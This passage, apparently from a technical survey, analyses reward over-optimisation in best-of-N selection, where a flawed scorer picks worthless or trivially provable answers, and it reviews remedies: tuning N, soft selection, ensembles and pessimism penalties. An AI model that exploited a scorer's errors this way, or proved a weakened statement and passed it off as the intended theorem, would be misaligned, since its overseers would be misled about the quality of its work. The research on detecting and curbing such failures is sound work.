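A more common problem is a correct proof of the wrong statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that every continuous function f on a non-empty compact set reaches a maximum. The formal version should be that some x in the set satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. If the translator reverses the order of the quantifiers, it becomes that for every y there is an x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivially true because x can be y. Lean accepts both as well-formed statements, and a proof of the trivial one would pass.

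Selection can favour such mistakes if the model both translates the problem and proves it. Suppose 90% of its translations are faithful and it proves 1% of those, while the other 10% are mistranslations that are trivial to prove, and it proves all of them. Then p = 0.9% and f = 10%, so only 8% of the accepted proofs prove the intended theorem, even though the proof checker never makes a mistake.

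One safeguard is to choose the formal statement before anyone looks for a proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of several thousand formal statements that Google DeepMind started for this purpose. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, a formal proof could confirm it against a statement already in the collection.

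Statements written in advance can also be wrong. The collection's developers regularly run automatic provers on it, and find that the resulting proofs and disproofs mainly expose faulty statements. The best-known case is Erdős Problem 124. Harmonic's system Aristotle proved the collection's formal statement of the problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes the proof as exploiting a statement weaker than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the statement had an unintended extra assumption, but that the proof didn't use it. The accounts may refer to different flaws, since a proof can ignore the extra assumption and still establish less than Erdős intended.

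A person can check one formal statement far more easily than thousands of candidate proofs, but even careful review misses errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that its developers translated theorems from 50 papers by hand and reviewed the results. When they then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mistakes, the models found errors in the translations for 11 papers. In another seven papers, the models found that the theorem was false as stated because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

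## Setting the number of candidates and softening the choice

The simplest remedy for over-optimisation is to stop adding candidates before true quality starts to fall. Khalaf and colleagues call the best stopping point the *hacking threshold*. They define it for any selection method with a setting that raises both the average score and the KL divergence from the base model as it increases. For best-of-N, that setting is N. Every setting above the threshold gives lower true quality, even though the score and the divergence keep rising.

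### How often quality can turn

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as N grows, true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They assume that candidates are independent, that no two answers tie, that true quality has a lower and an upper limit, and that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last assumption isn't very restrictive, because replacing each score with its quantile doesn't change which candidate scores highest.

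The theorem allows four outcomes: quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or get worse from the start. Despite its title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", quality will improve steadily if the highest-scoring answers are also the best ones. Gui and colleagues found other patterns on MBPP+, the set of short Python exercises. Accuracy with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 points lower by N = 32. With three other reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, accuracy fell from the start, by 7.6 to 17.1 points.

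As stated, the theorem is too strong. In the earlier example, 69% of answers are bad, 30% are good, and the top-scoring 1% are worthless. If the top-scoring 0.01% are instead good, best-of-N returns a good answer 88% of the time at N = 10, about 5% of the time near N = 460, and 63% of the time at N = 10,000. As N grows from 1, the success rate rises, falls, and then rises again. The proof fails because it applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with N.

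Gui and colleagues prove a correct version. Let q(u) again be the average true quality of answers at score quantile u. The best-of-N curve can't change direction more often than q(u) does, so a single turn is guaranteed only if q(u) has a single peak. An extra candidate changes the result only if it outscores the current leader. The chance that the leader is below quantile u and the newcomer above it is u^N·(1 − u), which is largest at u = N/(N + 1). Whether an 11th candidate improves average quality therefore depends mostly on whether q(u) is rising or falling around the 0.91 quantile, while for a 101st candidate it depends mostly on the 0.99 quantile. As N grows, the range of quantiles that matters most moves up, and averaging over that range can smooth out a turn in q(u) but can't create one.

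### Soft best-of-N and best-of-Poisson

Another remedy is to keep N large but make the choice less strict. *Soft best-of-N* picks candidate i at random with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). With three candidates scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probabilities are:

| λ | Scores 0.9 | Scores 0.8 | Scores 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| 5 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
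| 20 | 88% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. Unlike best-of-N, the method depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ that suits one scorer may be far too high for another.

As N grows, the distribution of selected answers approaches the exponentially tilted distribution, which is the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that for scores between 0 and 1, the average score falls short of the tilted distribution's by a fraction of at most M/(M + N). Here M = e^λ / E[e^(λ·score)] − 1, and E is the average over the base model's answers. If scores are evenly spread and λ = 10, M is about 9, so about 80 candidates limit the shortfall to roughly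 10%, and 900 limit it to 1%.

*Best-of-Poisson*, described earlier, runs best-of-N with a random number of candidates. It approximates the tilted distribution very closely with far fewer samples. Its only setting is μ, the average number of candidates beyond the first. When scores are evenly spread, it needs about ten candidates on average to match the tilted distribution's average score at λ = 10.

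Neither method is necessarily better than plain best-of-N with a well-chosen N. In the original example with 1% worthless answers, best-of-10 returns a good answer 88% of the time. At their best settings, best-of-Poisson and soft best-of-N with very many candidates both reach 86%. They trade score against divergence nearly optimally, but the score is wrong for the worthless answers. The advantage of soft best-of-N is that a large N is safe once λ is right. With 256 candidates, it still returns a good answer about 86% of the time, compared with 8% for best-of-N.

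### HedgeTune

To find the best setting for any of the three methods, Khalaf and colleagues designed a procedure called *HedgeTune*. For best-of-N, it works like this:

1. Collect a set of answers with both a score and a measure of true quality for each. The second can come from an answer key or from a judge that is too expensive to use on every request.
2. Replace each score with its quantile, which gives an estimate of q(u).
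3. Find the N that solves ∫₀¹ q(u)·(1 + N·ln u)·u^(N−1) du = 0.
4. Round it to the nearest whole number.

The left side of the equation is proportional to the rate at which true quality changes with N. The factor 1 + N·ln u is negative below the quantile e^(−1/N) and positive above it, because a larger N moves probability from lower-scoring answers to higher-scoring ones. At N = 10, the sign changes at the 0.905 quantile. When the equation holds, increasing N further brings no gain. For the example with 1% worthless answers, the solution is 9.996, so HedgeTune returns 10.

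For best-of-Poisson, the program solves a similar equation for μ. For soft best-of-N, it fixes N and looks for the λ at which higher scores are no longer associated with higher quality among the answers the method would select from the same candidates. Khalaf and colleagues warn that this case is harder because their theorem doesn't cover it and the standard estimates were numerically unstable.

A developer could skip the equation and use the WebGPT estimator on the same labelled answers to calculate true quality at every N up to the size of the pool, then pick the N with the highest quality. This also avoids mistaking a low point for a peak, since the equation holds at both.

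Khalaf and colleagues first tested the methods on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They treated a reward model's scores as true quality and built a faulty scorer by reversing the order of the top summaries. Even when the fault affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with the best λ improved true quality by about 10% over best-of-N when there were around 50 or more candidates.

A more realistic experiment followed the design of Gao and colleagues and used a reward model trained on human preferences as a stand-in for people. The researchers trained scorers with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 of the stand-in's judgements, sometimes after corrupting a quarter of the labels. Each scorer then rated 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where quality rose and then fell, tuning N or μ found the peak, and soft best-of-N with a tuned λ reached the same level without the later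 decline. Where the scorer's ratings consistently conflicted with the stand-in's, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the scorer. The experiment needed true-quality scores for about ten million answers, far more than people could label.

### When softening helps

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derive bounds on how much true quality soft best-of-N loses compared with always giving the best answer. Score and true quality both run from 0 to 1. Let C₁ be 1 divided by the base model's probability of giving the answer that the scorer likes most, and C₂ the same for the answer that is truly best. Then

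loss ≤ √ε(λ) · (√C₁ + √C₂) + √(2·log(1 + (C₁ − 1)/N)) + (log C₂)/λ.

Here ε(λ) measures the scorer's squared error. At λ = 0 it is the ordinary average, but as λ grows it gives more weight to large errors, until only the largest one counts. The second term shrinks as N grows. The third comes from softening the choice, since a random choice sometimes passes over the best candidate.

For ordinary best-of-N, λ is infinite, so the third term disappears but the first depends on the scorer's single worst error. Softening therefore lowers the bound when the worst error is much larger than the typical one, and raises it when the scorer is perfect. However, a smaller upper bound does not prove that the loss is smaller, and these bounds are very loose. If C₁ and C₂ are both 100, the best-of-N bound exceeds 1 when the worst error exceeds 0.05, even though the loss can never exceed 1. C₁ and C₂ are extremely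 large for a page of reasoning, because the model would almost never repeat it word for word.

A more useful result of theirs is that the KL divergence of soft best-of-N from the base model is at most log(N / (1 + (N − 1)·e^(−λ))), which never exceeds λ. With λ = 2, even 1,000 candidates can't move the answers more than 2 nats from the base model, whereas best-of-1,000 can move them 5.9 nats.

Aminian and colleagues also tested the method on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A small open model wrote up to 256 answers to each prompt, one of two reward models scored them, and a language model judged how harmless the selected answer was. With the weaker reward model, best-of-N got worse at large N, and softening the choice reduced the decline. But switching to the stronger reward model helped far more than softening did. It raised the harmlessness scores to above 0.8, while those with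 the weaker model all stayed between roughly 0.48 and 0.52.

### One setting for many prompts

The same N is used for every prompt, although the best N can vary greatly from prompt to prompt. Suppose half the prompts are easy for the base model, with 50% of answers good, 40% bad and 10% overrated. The other half are hard, with 5% good, 94.9% bad and 0.1% overrated. As before, the scorer ranks overrated answers first and bad ones last.

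| N | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 28% |
| 4 | 63% | 18% | 41% |
| 14 | 23% | 51% | 37% |
| 77 | under 0.1% | 91% | 45% |

The best single setting, N = 77, returns a good answer 45% of the time, and almost all of its successes are on hard prompts. Using N = 3 for the easy prompts and N = 77 for the hard ones would raise the average to 79%. As N increases, average accuracy peaks twice, even though accuracy on each type of prompt peaks only once, so a developer who increased N until accuracy fell would stop at 4 instead of reaching 77.

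The other difficulty is getting labels, because the best N depends on the base model, the scorer and the prompts, and a change to any of them can make an old calibration wrong. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger judge where human labels are too expensive, but a judge that shares the scorer's mistakes, as the learned measures did in the translation experiment, will make too large an N look good.

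Where labels exist, a modest number of them can be enough to set N. Gui and colleagues split the prompts of each task in two, chose a cap on N using one half, and tested it on the other. They lowered N from 32 only if the four highest-scoring answers in each set of 32 were worse, on average, than expected from the rest of the set. Over 65 combinations of task and reward model, the cap raised accuracy by 0.85 points over best-of-32. For the six combinations whose highest-scoring answers were bad, all on MBPP+, the gain was 9.2 points. A version of soft best-of-N that uses ranks instead of scores did about equally well.

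Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, needed only 200 labelled questions to tune a more general version of soft best-of-N that combines several scorers and can give any of them a negative weight. On a multiple-choice science test, they paired a model that was right 63.4% of the time with an artificial scorer whose accuracy they could vary. When the scorer was right less than 40% of the time, a method like HedgeTune could only ignore it. A negative weight made the scorer useful again, because the answer it scored highest was probably wrong.

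They also combined the confidence of four small language models to select answers to GSM8K problems. Once they had tuned the weights used to combine the scores, always taking the candidate with the highest combined score worked better than sampling a candidate with probability proportional to e^score. Softening the choice compensates for a flawed scorer, so there is less reason to do it after fixing the flaw.

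### Deciding when to stop on each prompt

An adaptive rule chooses N separately for each prompt, based on the scores so far. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats this as the Pandora's box problem from economics, in which a searcher pays to open boxes and keeps the best prize. The searcher should stop when the expected improvement from one more box is less than its cost. How high the scores might go is unknown in advance, so the program draws a minimum number of candidates and fits an exponential curve to the upper half of their transformed scores. It updates the estimate after each new candidate, and each update takes less than a hundredth of a second.

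*BEACON* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the average and spread of the scores as they come in. Its rule stops sampling sooner if candidates take more compute to generate or the best score so far is high, and later if the scores vary widely or the program has more of its budget left.

These rules can save a lot of computing, but they weigh the computing used against gains in the score, not gains in true quality. In the example with 1% worthless answers, suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the best score so far is b, one more candidate will improve it by an average of (1 − b)²/2, so the program stops once that is less than the smallest gain that would justify the computing for another candidate.

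| Cost per candidate | Stops at a score of | Average number of candidates | Returns a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.048 | 0.69 | 3.2 | 97% |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0% |

Reducing the compute needed for each candidate makes the answers worse here, because the program then waits for a score that only worthless answers reach. With the right threshold, however, stopping early beats the best fixed N, which succeeds 88% of the time. Finding that threshold also requires labels. Heavy-tailed errors are another danger for a rule like *BEACON*'s, since they widen the spread of the scores, which tends to keep the program sampling.

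In an experiment with known answers, Korman returned the first candidate whose verifier score passed a threshold. On the Countdown arithmetic puzzles, this method was more accurate with about two candidates per puzzle than an adaptive majority vote with any number of candidates. The vote stopped when the leading answer was a set number of votes ahead. A verifier can accept the first candidate, but the vote needs at least two if the required lead is more than one.

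Better stopping rules exist for voting. A rule by Aggarwal and colleagues estimates the probability that the runner-up is actually the model's more common answer, and stops sampling when that probability is low enough. *Best-of-∞* (2025) later proposed another adaptive rule, which matched or beat the first at the same compute with three open reasoning models. Both rules stop when more samples are unlikely to change the winner. If the model's most common answer is wrong, stopping early saves samples but does not correct the answer.

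## Marking down scores that are likely to be wrong

Reward models learn mostly from typical answers, so some scores are more reliable than others. Changing N or softening the choice doesn't account for this, because it affects every candidate in the same way. *Pessimism*, a principle from reinforcement learning, means ranking options by a cautious estimate of their value, with more caution where there is less evidence. Suppose one candidate scores 0.90 with a margin of error of 0.30, and another scores 0.80 with a margin of 0.05. Best-of-N returns the first, but a pessimistic rule subtracts the margins, which gives 0.60 and 0.75, and returns the second. The maximin rule for search does something similar with sets of prefixes.

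Reward models don't supply a margin of error, so researchers have to estimate it in some other way.

### Ensembles of reward models

One way to find scores that are likely to be wrong is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and see how much they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this by repeating the experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts in place of people. The researchers then trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, varying only the order of the data and the random starting values of the final layer.

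They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. This invented example shows how the three rules treat different mistakes:

| Candidate | Scores from the five members | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Bad, one member overrates it | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
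| Bad, all members overrate it | 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The mean ranks the second candidate above the good one because one huge mistake outweighs four accurate scores. The other two rules reject it, but no rule rejects the third candidate.

Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 candidates per prompt. At the largest N, ensembles improved the stand-in's rating of the selected answer by up to about 30% over the average single scorer, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were flipped to imitate disagreement between people. These percentages depend on where the rating scale puts zero, so the shape of the curves is better evidence. With flipped labels, quality still rose and then fell as N grew when answers were selected by the ensemble's mean score, but it did not decline with the minimum or the variance penalty. Ensembles of four scorers worked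 about as well as ensembles of five, while ensembles of three were noticeably worse.

The minimum and the variance penalty need an extra precaution. Reward scores have no fixed zero point, so one member might score every answer to a certain prompt ten points lower than the others. The minimum would then always be that member's score, and the other four would have no influence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevented this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

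### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also studied how different the members need to be. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two from different pretraining runs chose different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave each other's winners much higher scores than models from different runs did, which suggests that they shared many mistakes.

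On summaries of Reddit posts, the summary chosen by a single reward model beat the base model's summary 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of five reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of five from separate pretraining runs raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of their errors. A language model that had not seen those comparisons also rated the ensembles' choices above those of single reward models. However, pretraining five large models to build one scorer is usually too expensive.

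Even in the most varied ensembles, every member rewarded the same bad habits. An assistant trained with reinforcement learning on the ensemble's scores wrote roughly 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. People had not favoured lists in that data, where the share was about the same among preferred and rejected answers. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. A model trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers. These are extreme cases, because reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its original behaviour than best-of-64 can.

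Adding members doesn't solve this, because averaging can't remove the error they share and their disagreement doesn't reveal it. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, and each member's error also has a variance of 1, half of which is common to all members. If everything is normally distributed and the errors are unrelated to quality, selecting with one member achieves 71% of the gain from a perfect scorer. The mean of five achieves 79%, and no number of members can achieve more than 82%. If the errors were independent, five members would achieve 91%.

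Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared errors to a known weakness of ensembles, whose members tend to disagree about borderline cases but often extrapolate in the same way far from their training data. This may also explain why Coste and colleagues got more encouraging results. Their stand-in for people, like that of Gao and colleagues, could have had the same biases as the scorers.

### How far best-of-N can fall short

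Huang and colleagues ask what a selection method can guarantee when the program has only one score per answer and no estimate of which scores are wrong.

Let J(π) be the average true quality of the answers that a model π gives to a prompt. The *regret* of a selection method is

regret = J(π\*) − J(π̂),

where π̂ is the distribution of the answers it selects and π\* is any better model worth comparing it with. How hard it is to match π\* depends on how often the base model, π_ref, already gives the same answers. The *coverage coefficient* measures this:

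C = average of π\*(y) / π_ref(y), over answers y drawn from π\*.

C is the average factor by which π\* raises the probability of its answers relative to the base model. If the base model is right 5% of the time, and π\* is the same model restricted to its correct answers, each correct answer becomes 20 times as likely and C = 20. A small C means good answers are already common in the base model.

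The scorer's error, ε², is the average squared difference between score and true quality over the base model's answers. The score of an answer that the base model gives with probability 1/C can be wrong by as much as √C·ε without raising this average above ε². Huang and colleagues prove that, as a result, no method can guarantee a regret below ¼·√(C·ε²) when C is at least 16.

For best-of-N, if scores and quality both run from 0 to 1, they prove that regret is at most a constant times

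C·log(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²).

The first term is the loss from not finding a good enough answer, and it shrinks as the program draws more candidates. The second is the loss from relying on wrong scores. It grows with N because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it is under the base model, so an error on a rare answer can matter far more after selection than before.

The table shows both terms for C = 20 and ε = 0.01, leaving out the constant and the logarithm.

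| N | C/N | √(N·ε²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 250 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sum is smallest at N = (2C/ε)^(2/3), or 252 here. Because of the missing factors, these numbers don't predict the regret of any real system, but they show how the bound behaves. This N is larger when the scorer is more accurate or when good answers to the prompt are rarer.

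Even with the best N, the guarantee falls short of the theoretical limit. The guarantee scales as ε^(2/3), where ε is the scorer's typical error, while the limit scales as ε. Making the error eight times smaller therefore improves the guarantee only fourfold. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N does this badly for every N. The shortfall arises because N controls both how widely the program searches and how heavily it relies on the scores.

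### InferenceTimePessimism

Their alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, uses a separate setting, β, for caution. It works like this:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff t at which max(0, (score − t)/β) averages 1 over the N answers.
3. Use that quantity as each answer's weight. Answers below the cutoff get zero, and above it the weight rises in a straight line with the score.
4. Go through a second batch of N answers in order, and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by (1 − t)/β, the weight of a perfect score.
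5. Return the first accepted answer. If the program accepts none, return one further draw from the base model.

In their experiments, the researchers reused the first batch in step 4 and fell back on best-of-N if the program accepted nothing. With three answers scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the weights correspond to these probabilities:

| β | Cutoff | Scores 0.9 | Scores 0.8 | Scores 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
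| 0.02 | 0.84 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 44% | 38% | 18% |

These weights maximise the average score minus β times the *χ² divergence* from the base model. This divergence is (C − 1)/2, where C is now the coverage coefficient of the selected answers. Soft best-of-N approximates the same trade-off with KL divergence in place of χ², which penalises answers that are rare under the base model much less. Suppose a method returns an answer 1% of the time, 10,000 times as often as the base model does. That answer adds 0.01 × ln 10,000 ≈ 0.09 to the KL divergence, but 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to C. The larger penalty is appropriate because a scorer can misjudge rare answers most.

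The weights average 1, so the cutoff can't be more than β below the average score. This means no weight can exceed 1 + 1/β, however many answers the program draws. In best-of-N, the corresponding limit is N. Extra samples help InferenceTimePessimism estimate the cutoff more accurately and make it more likely to accept an answer, but they don't strengthen selection indefinitely.

Once N is larger than about 1/β times a logarithmic factor, regret is at most a constant times

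√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β.

N no longer appears in the guarantee. With β = ε/√C, all three terms equal √(C·ε²), which matches the theoretical limit up to a constant factor. In the example with C = 20 and ε = 0.01, this β is about 0.002, so the method needs at least several hundred samples. Huang and colleagues call the method "scaling-monotonic", but if it does better than its guarantee at some N, a larger N can still lower quality towards the guarantee, though not below it.

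Nobody knows C or ε for a new prompt, so a developer has to tune β on labelled examples. This is still easier than tuning N, since a larger compute budget doesn't require a new β.

Huang and colleagues tested the method with Phi-3-Mini, a small open model, and four reward models. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the base model, with a limit of 8,192 samples per question.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
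|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| Armo-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

Pessimism clearly helped with OASST on GSM8K, where best-of-N had made the answers worse. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β but not the best N.

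They give a good reason for the small gains. If answers are either right or wrong, and π\* is the base model restricted to its correct answers, π\* raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. The chance that N candidates include no correct answer then shrinks exponentially with N, so best-of-N can use a smaller N and still perform almost as well as the theoretical limit. Pessimism should have a larger advantage where some answers are better than others rather than just right or wrong, but these tests didn't measure that.

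### When success means winning comparisons

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N. Adam Block co-wrote both papers. The two papers' theorems don't contradict each other because they use different measures of success and scorer error.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Average true quality | Win rate against the base model |
| Scorer error | Squared difference between score and quality | Share of pairs in the wrong order |
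| Best-of-N with the best N | Can fall well short of the limit | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-N with too large an N | Gets worse | Gets worse |

The second measure of error, ε_pw, is the chance that the better of two typical answers gets the lower score. A pair that is tied in score or in true quality, but not both, counts as half an error. Like best-of-N, ε_pw depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the squared error also depends on their scale.

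They also replace C with the *E_M-divergence*, which is the total probability cut off when π\*'s probability for each answer is capped at M times the base model's. If π\* is always right and the base model is right 5% of the time, the E_M-divergence is 1 − M/20 for M up to 20, and zero after that.

Their bound on the loss of win rate is a constant times

N·ε_pw·log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N/log(1/ε_pw).

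The first term grows with N for the same reason as in the earlier bound. In the earlier example, 1% of answers are worthless and the scorer ranks them first. If worthless answers count as worse than bad ones, the scorer puts about 2% of all pairs in the wrong order. Without the logarithm, the first term is then 0.2 at N = 10 and reaches 1 at N = 50, where the bound no longer guarantees anything.

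This is the best worst-case guarantee that any method can give, up to a logarithmic factor. In the earlier theory, best-of-N fails in cases that involve rare answers of exceptional quality, but such answers have little effect on win rate. Suppose the best 1% of answers have a quality of 1 and all the others lie between 0 and 0.1. An answer that beats 98% of the others has nearly the highest possible win rate, even though its quality is at least 0.9 below the best.

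Win rate suits tasks where people only compare answers, but it ignores how bad a bad answer is. If a medical assistant gives a dangerous dose in 1% of its answers, those answers lower its win rate by at most one percentage point, even though the harm could outweigh all its other improvements. Average quality is the better measure there if someone can quantify the harm.

Under both theories, too large an N is harmful, and Sriraman and Block propose a simple remedy. The program draws N answers, keeps the N/M with the highest scores, and returns one of those at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, it picks at random from the top 50. If N is no larger than M, only one answer remains, so the method is ordinary best-of-N. The loss of win rate is at most a constant times E_M + M·ε_pw + 1/N. M stays fixed as N grows, so drawing more samples only improves this bound.

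This rule works very well in the example with 1% worthless answers, 30% good ones and 69% bad ones. The table gives the best result for each method, assuming scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and every method except best-of-N has very many candidates.

| Method | Best setting | Returns a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-N | Tuned λ | 86% |
| Best-of-N | N = 10 | 88% |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β = 0.05 | 94% |
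| Random choice from the top scorers | Top 31% | 97% |

Random choice works better here because all the good answers are equally good and fill the score range just below the worthless ones. If quality kept rising with the score inside the top 31%, choosing at random would ignore some useful information in the scores. The result also depends heavily on the cutoff, since choosing at random from the top 2% would return a good answer only half the time.

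Sriraman and Block prove that InferenceTimePessimism loses far more win rate than their rule in some cases, even with the best β. They expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice when quality doesn't have to hold up at large N, since their rule performs similarly and M needs tuning just as N does.

### Recognising unfamiliar answers

InferenceTimePessimism and the top-share rule use only the scores, so they give two candidates with the same score the same chance of being selected, even if one is an ordinary solution and the other is gibberish. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead estimates how unfamiliar each answer is, without training several reward models.

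Their method, *caution*, reverses a technique for encouraging exploration in reinforcement learning. In that technique, a network learns to predict some features of the situations an agent meets. Its predictions are poor in unfamiliar situations, and the agent gets a bonus for visiting them. Caution turns the bonus into a penalty:

1. Sample ordinary answers from the base model to a set of training prompts.
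2. Run the reward model on each answer and record its internal activations at a chosen layer.
3. Train a small second network, the *predictor*, to reproduce those activations from the prompt and answer.
4. For each new candidate, measure the squared distance between the predicted and actual activations.
5. Put the scores and distances on a common scale, subtract a multiple of the distance from the score, and return the candidate with the highest result.

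Training the predictor requires prompts but no labels. At selection time, the extra work costs about as much as scoring the candidates again.

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with OASST. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K's training problems, then tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

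| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak by 3.3 points. The paper's headline improvement of 15.5% compares the penalised peak to the unpenalised result at N = 512. With both measured at N = 512, the improvement is 9.6 points, or about 13%. The paper describes accuracy as rising steadily with N, but accuracy with the penalty falls by 1.5 points from its peak.

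On the other two tests, the program did better when it ignored the reward model and picked the answer most familiar to the predictor. Yu and colleagues explain this by arguing that the reward model becomes misleading on problems much harder than those it was trained on. This is convincing for BIG-Bench Hard, where the answer the reward model scored highest out of 512 was wrong more than 98% of the time. Subtracting a penalty from such a poor score only partly corrects it. A heavier penalty would bring the combined score closer to the penalty alone, but a developer would need labelled answers to know that the reward model should get so little weight.

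The penalty's weight matters on GSM8K as well. In a separate run, Yu and colleagues varied the penalty's share of the combined score from 0 to 1. Accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% with no penalty, 72.5% with a share of 0.2, 76.0% with 0.4, and 81.0% with 0.8. They conclude that the method doesn't need delicate tuning, but this holds only for shares of about 0.6 or more.

The penalty favours familiar-looking answers, which are not necessarily correct, and some of its success may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, a long, wrong solution that left out the final-answer line specified in the prompt ranked first among 1,000 answers by reward score and 996th after the penalty. For another question, a short, correct solution that followed the format rose from 976th to first. If the grading program looks for the answer in that format, choosing familiar-looking answers will raise accuracy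 even when the reasoning is no better. Majority voting also favours typical answers, so it would have been a useful comparison, but the main experiments leave it out.

The larger predictors had about half the error of the small ones on ordinary answers, but penalties based on them made selection slightly less accurate. Yu and colleagues think the larger predictors had also become good at predicting the activations for unfamiliar answers, which makes those answers harder to detect. Using a random, untrained network in place of the reward model's activations worked much less well, with at most 74.9% accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512.

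The paper includes a theorem for a simplified case in which answers are normally distributed vectors and the reward model is wrong only along certain directions. Under plain best-of-N, the selected answer falls further behind the best candidate as N grows. With a suitable penalty, the gap stays below a fixed limit. The theorem supports the penalty as a remedy for the winner's curse, but it doesn't explain the steep declines in the experiments, because in the simplified case the selected answer keeps improving with N even without the penalty.

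### When caution costs too much

Any pessimistic rule will sometimes reject an answer that is unusual because it is unusually good. Yu and colleagues criticise InferenceTimePessimism as too conservative for this reason: it restricts all unusual answers, whether or not the scorer is likely to be wrong about them. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) try to decide how cautious to be for each prompt.

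They base the decision on how the scores are distributed near the maximum. With scores between 0 and 1, they assume that the share of answers within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). If κ = 0.5, only 1% of answers score above 0.9, and if κ = 2, 32% do. They call the first case light-tailed and the second heavy-tailed, which is not the usual meaning of a heavy tail, given earlier. When high scores are rare, they favour selecting strongly, because a cautious rule would seldom pick one of the few promising answers. When high scores are common, strong selection gains little and gives the scorer's errors more influence.

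The program estimates κ from roughly the √N highest scores, then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value of κ across prompts. It then picks an answer at random with probability proportional to

[1 + (α − 1)·score/λ]^(1/(α−1)).

As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weighting of soft best-of-N. At α = 2, the weight rises linearly with the score. With λ = 0.1, an answer scoring 0.9 is 55 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5 under exponential weighting, 2.5 times as likely at α = 1.5, and 1.7 times as likely at α = 2.

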